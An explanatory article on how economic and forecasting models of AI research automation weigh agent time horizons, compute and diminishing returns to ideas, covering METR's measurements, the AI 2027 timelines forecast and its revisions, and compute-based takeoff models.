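# How quantitative models of AI research automation weight agent autonomy against compute and ideas

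## The inputs to AI research and how models combine them

AI research automation means that AI systems take over the work of building better AI: having ideas, writing code, running experiments and deciding what to try next. Some of this has already happened. At the AI company Anthropic, AI systems wrote a few percent of approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Economists and forecasters have built mathematical models to estimate when AI will be able to do the rest of the work, and how much faster AI will improve once it does.

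Modellers reach very different answers, mostly because they disagree about which research input is scarce. At any moment, one input may be so scarce that adding more of the others helps little. That input is called the binding constraint. For example, computing power is the binding constraint in a laboratory full of brilliant people with no chips to test their ideas on, but if the laboratory gained plenty of chips and lost its people, the constraint would become the lack of people.

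Some modellers think the main limit on AI research is how long AI agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) can work without help. Others think it is computing power, and others think it is the supply of new ideas, since researchers tend to find the easy ones first. Most of the models still take their inputs from the same short list and use two equations from economics.

### Labour and the three uses of compute

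Research labour is the thinking, coding and planning that goes into AI research, whether people or AI systems do it. The other main input is compute, which means computing power or an amount of computation. AI companies use compute in three ways, which are easy to confuse because the same chips can serve all three.

Training compute is the computation used to train a given model. Experiment compute, which some sources call research compute or R&D compute, is used to test research ideas through small trial runs, comparisons between methods, and models that are never released. Inference compute is used to run a trained model, for example to answer customers or do research.

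Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final training runs for released models accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024. At two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the figures were 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and models that were not released. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024. Those totals come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include a projection for the last quarter.

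Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly where it draws the line between training and research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) used a press report that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training. On Denain and Wu's figures, OpenAI spent about nine dollars on other R&D compute for every dollar on final runs. The two ratios count different things. OpenAI's "training" budget was about $3 billion, but its final runs cost only about $500 million, so most of what it called training was probably some form of exploration. Comparing two models of AI research therefore requires checking which ratio each one uses.

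Inference is the newest of the research inputs. Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI did no research labour before 2025, and considered even 2024 a borderline case. That assumption would clearly be wrong for 2026. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, as quoted in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). Willison (2026) describes on his software weblog an OpenAI chart in which the company's median researcher spent almost nothing per day on coding agents in February and roughly $600 per day by late August. Cunningham and colleagues could find no data on what fraction of any company's research budget goes to inference, which is a large gap because several models treat this input as decisive.

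Whitfill and Wu turn inference compute into research labour with a simple sum:

L = H + (A × I) / c

L is total research labour, H is the human part, I is inference compute, and c is the compute needed to run one AI researcher. A is software quality. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.

Chan and colleagues estimate the size of that second term. OpenAI can generate roughly ten trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, and a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, and they allow for an error of a factor of ten either way. The estimate applies only if an AI system can do expert-level research at about today's running costs, which the calculation assumes.

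The usual measure of an agent's ability to work alone is its time horizon, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, however long the agent takes. An agent with a 50% time horizon of eight hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. Most forecasts of this kind extrapolate measurements published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems.

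### Software progress and effective compute

Software progress means better algorithms, data and training methods, which give more capability from the same computation. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, also include scaffolding, the ordinary programs around a model that let it use tools and keep track of its work. Much software progress is unglamorous. In July 2026, OpenAI reported getting more output from its existing hardware through better caching and low-level code for its chips. It said its model GPT-5.6 Sol had delivered several of the gains autonomously, a small example of the feedback loop that all these quantitative models try to capture, in which AI contributes to AI progress.

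Cunningham and colleagues measure software progress by the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. If a result took 900 units of compute last year and takes 300 now, software efficiency has tripled. By one version of this measure, the cost of matching GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Other estimates they collect range from threefold a year for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, to tenfold a year for the whole training process. This wide range is a problem because the rate of software progress is a starting point for the models of research automation.

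Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from software progress. The measure is attractive because a single number can stand for everything that makes a model better. Training compute for notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. With the gains from software also tripling every year, effective compute would grow 12- to 15-fold a year.

Multiplying software by hardware assumes that a better algorithm is equally useful at every scale, and there is evidence against that. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and others, who found that pretraining algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models and only 1.5-fold at small scale. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues sketch an extreme alternative in which better algorithms add nothing until training compute has grown enough for them to help. If reality is close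 to this, software cannot advance much faster than hardware, and a model that multiplies the two will overstate what software can do with a fixed stock of chips.

"Effective compute" has a second meaning in this literature. Whitfill and Wu use it for inference compute multiplied by software quality, the A × I in their sum, which measures how many AI researchers a company can run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses it similarly, for the research input that physical compute supplies at the current level of efficiency. Effective compute in this sense can also grow faster than the hardware. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents (agentic inference) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

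*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* separates two effects that a single A combines. Better technology can yield more AI research from each unit of compute, and it can shrink the share of research tasks that only humans can do. A company with much more of the first effect than the second could have millions of cheap AI workers all waiting for a person to complete the same step. Much of the argument over autonomy and compute is about how much weight to give each effect.

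### How research effort turns into new ideas

The idea production function describes how research turns into progress. It comes from the economics of growth, where models of the early 1990s had a "scale effects" problem: they predicted that growth would speed up as the number of researchers rose. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialised economies contradicted this, and proposed a version that fits. Applied to AI, the function is usually some variant of

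Ȧ = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is software quality, and Ȧ is how much A improves per unit of time. F is research effort, θ is a constant that sets the units, and the exponents φ and λ determine how strongly Ȧ depends on A and F.

The exponent φ (phi) describes how past discoveries affect new ones. If φ is above zero, past discoveries help each researcher discover more, which *Growth and Ideas* (Jones, 2004) describes as standing on the shoulders of predecessors. If φ is below zero, past discoveries make new ones harder, which the paper compares to catching fish from a pond that starts with 100.

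There is a trap here. What people usually care about is the growth rate, the improvement as a proportion of what already exists:

Ȧ/A = θ × F^λ / A^(1−φ)

If φ is 0.5 and software quality has quadrupled, the same team makes twice as much absolute progress per year as before. But the base is four times as large, so the growth rate has halved. Ideas get harder to find in this sense whenever φ is below 1, even if past progress makes current research more productive in absolute terms. The best-known evidence comes from computer chips. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated that doubling chip density at the pace of Moore's Law took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

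The exponent λ (lambda) sets the duplication penalty, which economists also call "stepping on toes". Doubling the effort doubles progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.7 if λ is 0.75, because teams repeat each other's work or wait for each other's results. The penalty matters a lot for AI because automation could add millions of researchers at once.

For technology in general, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 0.75 and 1 − φ = 2.4. With those values, keeping the same growth rate after technology has doubled takes about nine times as many researchers. The increase needed for AI software may be much smaller. The ratio λ/(1 − φ), known as r or the returns to software research, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. The values above give an r of about 0.3, while most estimates for AI software are several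 times higher. The results of one family of models depend almost entirely on whether the true value is above or below 1.

To see why, suppose φ is 0, λ is 1, and research effort triples once, then stays constant. The growth rate triples immediately, then falls as A rises, returning to its original level by the time software is three times as good as at the start. Adding researchers once therefore speeds up progress only temporarily. For the faster growth to last, research effort has to keep growing. Automation could make this happen, because better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, but their number would have to grow fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

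Chan and colleagues point out that economists have checked the function against growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates in question here. The function also implies that infinite labour yields infinite progress in finite time, which cannot be right when some problems have to be solved in order. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also offers a different form, in which ideas never get harder to find but the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of the number of researchers. A tenfold increase in researchers then adds the same amount to the growth rate whether it takes the number from a thousand to ten thousand or from a million to ten million. The data do not clearly rule this form out, so the usual power function is partly a convention.

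The notation also varies between papers. Chan and colleagues write 1 − β where Whitfill and Wu write φ. Chan and colleagues use E for research labour, while Cunningham and colleagues use it for experiment compute.

### How labour and compute combine

The idea production function takes research effort, F, as a single number. The simplest way to get that number from labour and experiment compute is to leave one of them out. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, treat experiment compute as the only input in their main analysis. Adding human labour in an appendix hardly changes the result, with halved compute growth cutting the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. That comparison assumes human staff numbers grow at roughly their past pace, so it is weak evidence about a world in which AI multiplies research labour a thousandfold.

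For that case most modellers use a CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution:

F = [γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is experiment compute, L is research labour, and γ (gamma) is the weight on compute. If both inputs double, F doubles. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input replaces the other. Above 1 they are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Below 1 they are complements, and the scarce one limits output. At exactly 1 the formula breaks down, because ρ is zero, and the Cobb-Douglas function takes its place:

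F = K^γ × L^(1−γ)

Whitfill and Wu describe the intuitions behind high and low values of σ. It would be high if good researchers could make up for limited compute by designing better experiments and running them at small scale. It would be low if every idea still had to wait for a large, expensive test. Their estimates of σ are above or below 1 depending on how they define experiment compute.

Suppose AI multiplies research labour by ten while experiment compute stays fixed, with equal weights on the two inputs. At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1, so research effort rises to 1/(0.5 + 0.5/10), or 1.8, times its original level. It rises to the square root of ten, or 3.2, times that level at σ = 1, and to 4.3 times at σ = 2.

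| Research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times as much | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | no ceiling | no ceiling |

*Research effort relative to the start, with experiment compute fixed and equal weights*

At σ = 0.5, research effort can never more than double, even with a billion AI researchers, because compute limits what they can do. With ten times the labour, the optimist's estimate of research effort is about two and a half times the pessimist's. With a hundred times the labour, it is 15 times as large. Early evidence will therefore do little to settle the dispute, because the estimates differ widely only once labour has grown enormously.

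The results change gradually as σ falls below 1, though. Any value below 1 puts a ceiling on research effort, but the ceiling can be very high. At σ = 0.9 with equal weights, it is 512 times the starting level, and ten times the labour still gives 2.9 times the effort, close to the Cobb-Douglas figure. Such a bottleneck might not matter in practice for years.

The results also depend on the weights. At σ = 0.5, reducing the weight on compute from a half to a quarter raises the ceiling from two to four. In the Cobb-Douglas case, each input's exponent equals its share of spending if the company minimises its costs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training frontier models. With a third of the weight on labour, ten times the labour gives 2.2 times the effort, compared with 3.2 times under equal weights.

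The idea production function then converts research effort into software progress. With a duplication penalty of λ = 0.75, increasing research effort by factors of 1.8, 3.2 and 4.3 immediately increases the pace of software progress by factors of 1.6, 2.4 and 3.0. Even under the most favourable of the three assumptions, a tenfold increase in research labour therefore makes software progress only three times as fast.

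Cunningham and colleagues doubt that anyone knows the true shape of the function, since it depends on how AI researchers differ from human ones. They prefer to use the local response, the percentage change in progress from a 1% change in capability, which companies might be able to measure directly. That is sensible for judging the present, but anyone forecasting a world with a thousand times the labour still has to assume some shape for the function.

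In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, σ measures how easily one research task can replace another, not how easily compute can replace labour. A low value means that the tasks AI cannot do limit how much the others contribute, which could happen even with unlimited chips.

### Dates and speedups

These models produce two kinds of output. One is the year in which AI reaches some milestone, such as doing research projects that take a person months. The other is a speedup, which is how much faster AI improves after the milestone than before it.

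Chan and colleagues tentatively project that AI systems will complete projects of several months by mid-2028 if time horizons keep doubling about every three months, as they have since 2024. They also use estimates of r to calculate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, provided that r stayed at its estimated level and no other bottleneck appeared.

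The predicted date and the predicted speedup share almost no inputs. The date depends on a trend, a threshold and the assumption that the trend will hold, and it requires no theory of research. If time horizons doubled every six months instead of every three, the milestone would come later, but the calculation of what follows would not change. The speedup depends on φ, λ and σ, which the extrapolation doesn't use. If r turned out to be 0.5, AI might still be able to do months-long projects by mid-2028, but progress would then fade instead of accelerating.

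A model can therefore be sound on the date of automation and weak on the speedup that follows, or the reverse. A forecaster who extends a well-measured trend may get the date roughly right but have no basis for estimating a speedup. Whitfill and Wu suppose that an AI able to replace human researchers appears at some time t₀ and study what happens next, so their work doesn't help estimate t₀.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between "automatable" AI research and "self-sustaining acceleration", which people have long conflated. The mathematician I. J. Good, for example, wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably set off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues call AI research automatable when AI can make improvements at least as good as those human researchers make, at the same cost. Self-sustaining acceleration is a stronger condition,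 in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress with no growth in human labour, chips or other outside inputs. Eth and Davidson call it a software intelligence explosion when the acceleration comes from better software alone, on a fixed stock of chips. Research could become automatable without self-sustaining acceleration if ideas get harder to find quickly enough or compute for experiments runs short. Companies might also be slow to automate research that is automatable, because of regulation or inertia.

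The separation is imperfect because AI already does part of the research, so some of the speedup should arrive before the milestone and bring the date forward. A trend line includes this effect only to the extent that it already appears in the data. To do better, a forecaster has to know how much a more capable AI adds to the rate of software progress. METR (2026) considers this the most uncertain relationship in the model.

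## Forecasts that extrapolate how long agents can work alone

The simplest way to forecast when AI research will be automated is to extend the trend in time horizons until agents can complete whole research projects. Forecasters who do this have a good argument for treating autonomy as the binding constraint. Research projects last weeks or months, and much of the skill lies in keeping them on course, which means noticing that a result looks wrong, finding out why, and remembering what has already failed. An agent that can only do an hour's work at a time needs a person to do this, so a company can complete only as many projects as its staff have time to supervise.

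An agent that can finish a two-month project alone removes that limit. It can also work on the shortages that other modellers worry about, by looking for new ideas or for experiments that use less compute. On this view, the main question is when agents will be able to do projects of that length, and METR's measurements are the obvious evidence. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as calling them "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

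### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's method with 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. A program scores every attempt. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, rewriting a trading simulator to run much faster on graphics chips takes eight hours, and the longest tasks take about 30 hours.

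METR paid skilled people to attempt most of the tasks and used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. AI agents then attempted the same tasks. For each agent, the researchers fitted a curve on which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR (2026) gives the formula for reading a horizon off that curve:

T = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

T is the horizon at success rate p, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, which implies a β of about 0.86. With that slope, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has an 80% horizon of eight hours, a 90% horizon of about three hours and a 99% horizon of 12 minutes. The horizon therefore depends heavily on the reliability a research project needs, although nobody has tested the curve at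 99%, which would take many more tasks.

An agent's chance of success can also differ between tasks that are as long as its 50% horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent running GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The type of task mattered a lot, as well as its length.

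METR's measure of task length is relevant to research because a task counts as long only if nobody could easily split it up. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems are still one-hour tasks, but debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem, can be a long one.

### The trend and the 2026 readings

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching around 50 minutes with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Extending that trend, they projected that the horizon would reach one working month between late 2028 and early 2031.

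In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded the task set to 228 and more than doubled the number of tasks that take at least eight hours. The doubling time for 2019 to 2025 remained 196 days. On the new tasks, horizons doubled every 131 days from 2023 onward (95% interval 107 to 161), compared with every 165 days on the old tasks. From 2024 onward, they doubled every 89 days on the new tasks.

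Much of this apparent acceleration came from re-measuring old models. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR acknowledges that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks. It is less sensitive to errors in the human completion times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for those errors and found that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, although the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is fairly good news for forecasters, because a constant error in the horizons shifts the forecast date without changing the growth rate. But the analysis couldn't rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would change the rate.

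By early 2026, METR had too few hard tasks to measure the best agents precisely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The set contained 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. When an agent fails so few of the hardest tasks, the data hardly constrain the upper end of the estimate. METR had also measured human completion times for only five of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the others. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

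METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

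Cotra's predictions give a sense of how fast this is. In January 2026 her median guess for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. By March she expected more than 100. The November reading of a work week, or about 40 hours, is at the top of her January range and well below her March guess, though the comparison is rough because the tasks changed.

### The AI 2027 timelines forecast

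*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) is the best-known forecast built on this trend. It accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It estimated when a leading company would have a superhuman coder, defined as an AI that does any coding task in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 such agents for every human research engineer, using 5% of its compute. The definition doesn't include choosing which experiments to run.

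Their horizon-extension method starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. The forecasters then estimate the horizon that a superhuman coder needs. Lifland's median was 10 years of work and Jurkovic's was 1.5 months. They also estimate how the doubling time will change. Lifland gave a 45% chance that it would stay the same, 45% that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, and 10% that each would take 10% more. The simulation adds about four months to make the coder fast and cheap enough, subtracts about one month because companies have better models than they release, and speeds up progress as AI begins to help with research.

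A hand calculation without those adjustments shows how the forecast depends on the threshold and on whether the doublings speed up. Going from 15 minutes to ten work-years is an 80,000-fold increase, or just over 16 doublings. At a constant 4.5 months each, these take 6.1 years, ending in the spring of 2031. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, they take 3.1 years. Reaching Jurkovic's threshold requires ten doublings, which take 3.8 years at the constant rate or 2.4 with the speedup. The full simulation gave both forecasters a median of 2027.

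Lifland put more weight on a second method, benchmarks-and-gaps. It begins with RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems on which people typically spend eight hours. The forecasters fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores and predicted that AI would match the best humans on five of these problems in 2026. They then listed what such a system would still lack, and estimated how long each gap would take to close at the 2024 rate of AI progress. Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates.

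| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without supplied feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Company-specific work | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

*Median months to close each gap at the 2024 rate of progress*

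Lifland and Jurkovic consider the time horizon by far the largest gap. The FutureSearch forecasters thought that working without feedback would take longer, so the two groups disagree about whether autonomy is the main obstacle. This method gave medians of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch.

After outside criticism, Lifland revised both models in May 2025. His median moved from August 2027 to February 2029 for the horizon-extension model and from December 2028 to March 2030 for the benchmarks-and-gaps model. In December 2025 the forecasters disclosed that a coding error affecting the early speedups from AI had shifted the median by about nine months.

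### From milestones to speedups

That error concerned the AI R&D progress multiplier, which is how many times faster algorithms improve with AI's help than without it. Lifland's median multiplier for a superhuman coder was 8.5, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 40. Jurkovic's median was 5.5, with an 80% interval of 2 to 20. Both drew on *AI 2027*'s companion takeoff forecast, which covers the period after the superhuman coder arrives.

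The conversion estimates how long the next advance would take at the old pace and divides that time by the speedup in overall progress. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that better algorithms accounted for half of AI progress in 2024 and more compute for the other half. A multiplier of 8.5 speeds up only the algorithmic half, so overall progress becomes (8.5 + 1)/2, or 4.75, times as fast. An advance that would have taken a year then takes about two and a half months. The takeoff forecast repeats this calculation from one milestone to the next, with a higher multiplier each time, until it reaches superintelligence.

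AI also speeds up research before the superhuman coder arrives. If the research speed multiplier starts at 1.1 and ends at 8.5, the forecasters meant it to be 1.87 at the halfway point. Their code produced 3.06 because it interpolated the whole multiplier instead of only the part above 1.

The forecasters based these multipliers on their own judgement rather than on METR's data. In a December 2025 disclaimer, they argued that there wasn't enough evidence to do without intuition.

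### Seven doublings

Suppose the best agents had a 50% time horizon of 16 hours in May 2026, when METR set that as the limit of reliable measurement. Suppose also that automating research takes a horizon of one work-year, or 2,000 hours. The horizon would have to grow 125-fold, which is almost exactly seven doublings.

At 131 days each, seven doublings take 917 days, or 2.5 years. At 196 days they take 3.8 years. If the first takes 131 days and each later one takes 10% less time, the total is

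131 × (1 − 0.9⁷) / (1 − 0.9) = 683 days

or 1.9 years. The three dates are late 2028, early 2030 and early 2028.

| Doubling time | 16 hours to 1 work-year | 1 to 125 work-years |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 3.8 years | 3.8 years |
| 131 days | 2.5 years | 2.5 years |
| 131 days, then 10% less each time | 1.9 years | 0.9 years |

*Time for seven doublings, and for the next seven*

For the first seven doublings, the choice between the two measured rates matters more than whether the curve bends. After that, the bend matters more. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% adds 2.3 doublings, or ten months at 131 days per doubling.

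The November reading fits the faster cases. Starting from a work week in November 2026, the time agents can work alone would have to double 5.6 times to reach a work-year. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would happen in mid-2028.

### How long a horizon automation needs

A work-year is an arbitrary threshold, and forecasters have not agreed on an alternative. Lifland's 80% interval for the time horizon that a superhuman coder needs ran from one month to 1,200 years. He thought six months would be enough if the horizon were measured on real work and timed against the best people in the field. He raised this to ten years because METR's tasks provide better feedback, require less background knowledge, and were timed against people who were not the best in the field.

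Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix problems in METR's own code. A task that METR rates at ten hours might therefore take someone who already knows the code an hour or two.

Jurkovic drew the opposite lesson from the human results. METR's human testers also fail many long tasks, and by the same measure their horizon is only about 90 minutes. He reasoned that if people with a 90-minute horizon can do research, an AI might not need a horizon of years. He thought a one-month horizon would probably be enough to automate large parts of AI research with a little help from human colleagues.

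Cotra offers another reason for a low threshold. Several people can't usefully split up debugging one failing test, but a year-long software project is usually a collection of smaller pieces. If that holds generally, agents that reliably do 80-hour tasks could handle projects of any size, with some managing the others. Cotra doubts this will fully work, because splitting up a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. Research probably divides less neatly than software, since the result of one experiment often changes what the next one should be.

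Defenders of the method can reply that, under exponential growth, errors in the threshold have little effect on the forecast date. At 131 days per doubling, a tenfold error moves the date by only 14 months. That reply is reasonable for a tenfold error, but Lifland's interval covers a factor of 14,400, which moves the date by five years.

### The shape of the curve

The assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last implies that the horizon becomes infinite on a fixed date, because the doubling times have a finite sum. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the sum is 45 months. Starting from March 2025, agents would pass every threshold, however long, by the end of 2028.

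In a 2025 critique, the blogger titotal argued that the forecasters had chosen this curve without good evidence and that it drove the results. The hand calculation supports the second point. Lifland and Jurkovic disagreed most about the threshold, which Lifland set 80 times higher. At a constant doubling time, that difference puts their dates more than two years apart, but with acceleration the gap shrinks to eight months.

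Lifland and Jurkovic gave reasons for the bend. For people, going from one-month to two-month projects seems a smaller step than going from one day to two, and the same might be true of AI. Progress also looked faster in the recent data than in the older data. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025.

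A faster trend doesn't necessarily mean that progress will keep accelerating, because companies may have sped it up just once, by training agents more intensively. METR compared several curves on the data up to March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a fixed date. The 2026 figures don't clearly show continuing acceleration either. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, longer than the 89 days that METR measured in January for the period since 2024. The tasks changed in between, so this isn't strong evidence against acceleration, but a forecaster who assumed that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last would have expected a much shorter doubling time.

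Lifland partly accepted the criticism. His May 2025 revision made acceleration less likely at short horizons and more likely at long ones, which added five months to the horizon-extension median. The AI Futures Project's later model is still very sensitive to the curve.

Task length may also be an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard METR's tasks are for AI and compared this with how long they take people. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling in length. That steady rise is mildly reassuring for extrapolation from today's horizons, but nobody knows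 whether difficulty levels off again or rises steeply among tasks that take months.

### Clean tasks and messy research

METR's original tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Research has few of these features. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment or limited resources, and found that agents did worse on messier tasks than on less messy ones of the same length. But performance improved at similar rates on both. If that pattern holds for research, messiness delays automation by a fixed period and the trend can still be extrapolated.

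Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that time horizons estimated from benchmarks do not hold for real work. He compares data from inside OpenAI and Google with horizons he infers from the models' scores on an index of many benchmarks. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure for real work and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models in September 2026, he infers a horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for real work, or about 12 minutes.

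A constant 33-fold gap would be tolerable, because it amounts to five doublings, or less than two years at 131 days each. Naam's more damaging point is that the gap is widening, since OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than forecast between June and October. Four months of data from one company can't establish a trend, and a 12-minute horizon is hard to interpret without knowing how often OpenAI's staff succeed at the same work. But if agents do improve more slowly at real work than on benchmarks, extrapolating from the benchmarks gives the wrong date, however well METR measures performance on them.

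Models showed a different weakness on the open-ended tasks in METR's November update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train models intensively on coding and maths because a program can check the answers, but they have no such check for a choice of research direction. Being able to work alone for six months does not help an agent that has picked a poor question. This is the best reason to doubt that autonomy is decisive, and it supports the FutureSearch forecasters' view that working without feedback would be the hardest gap to close.

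### Compute and ideas inside the trend

The horizon trend is a line fitted to capability against release date. Between 2019 and 2025, companies greatly increased their training compute, hired more researchers and found better algorithms. The line combines the effects of all three, so forecasters can't tell from the trend alone how much of the growth comes from compute. Extending the line assumes that companies will keep making these improvements fast enough for horizons to keep doubling at the same rate.

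In benchmarks-and-gaps, Lifland and Jurkovic explicitly assumed that compute growth would halve from 2029 because companies would struggle to keep increasing their spending. They also halved the human contribution to progress from about 2028 because the research workforce would be growing more slowly. To combine this with AI's contribution, they took the geometric mean of two extreme cases, one in which AI only multiplies human work and one in which it only adds to it. If people and AI together were making progress at three times the old rate, halving the human contribution would reduce this to 1.5 times in the first case and 2.5 times in the second, for a mean of 1.9.

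The forecast accounts for limited experiment compute by discounting gains in researchers' productivity. Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that a 50% productivity gain might speed up algorithmic progress by only 15%, after allowing for compute bottlenecks. The speedup depends heavily on whether this discount grows or shrinks as AI takes over more of the work.

The original version also largely left out the possibility that ideas would get harder to find. Lifland's May 2025 revision added diminishing returns, so that each doubling of total research effort yields the same amount of progress. This delayed the horizon-extension median by 13 months, more than any of his other changes. The shape of the horizon curve, which attracted most of the criticism, accounted for five months of delay.

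## Takeoff models driven by training compute

Another family of models starts from the inputs that a time-horizon trend combines. In these models, AI can do a task once a company has trained a system with enough effective compute. Forecasters must estimate how much compute a task requires and how fast the largest training run will grow. Training compute is the limiting factor, and agents' ability to work alone follows from it. The main output is the length of the "takeoff", the time from when AI matters a great deal to the economy until it can do nearly all human thinking work.

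### The case for compute

The case for treating compute as decisive comes mostly from history. The computer scientist Rich Sutton argued in 2019 that researchers keep building human knowledge into AI systems, only for general methods that use more computation to overtake those systems. In 2020, researchers published "scaling laws", simple formulas that predict a language model's performance from its size and the amount of text it trains on. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025) gives an older example. In 1976 Hans Moravec estimated that the part of the human brain that handles vision had 1.6 million times the processing power of the computer vision systems of the day. At the pace of Moore's Law, computers would close that gap in about 40 years, and machine vision did become impressive around 2016.

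Compute is also much easier to measure than ideas or autonomy. Chips have known speeds and prices, and a new chip factory takes roughly two years to build and bring into production, so forecasters can predict some of the future supply.

Algorithms can still matter in this argument, because effective compute already includes them. The argument assumes that some amount of compute, however enormous, would have been enough to train a fully capable AI with the methods of 2020, an assumption nobody can test. It also assumes that effective compute tracks what agents can do, which is a separate empirical question.

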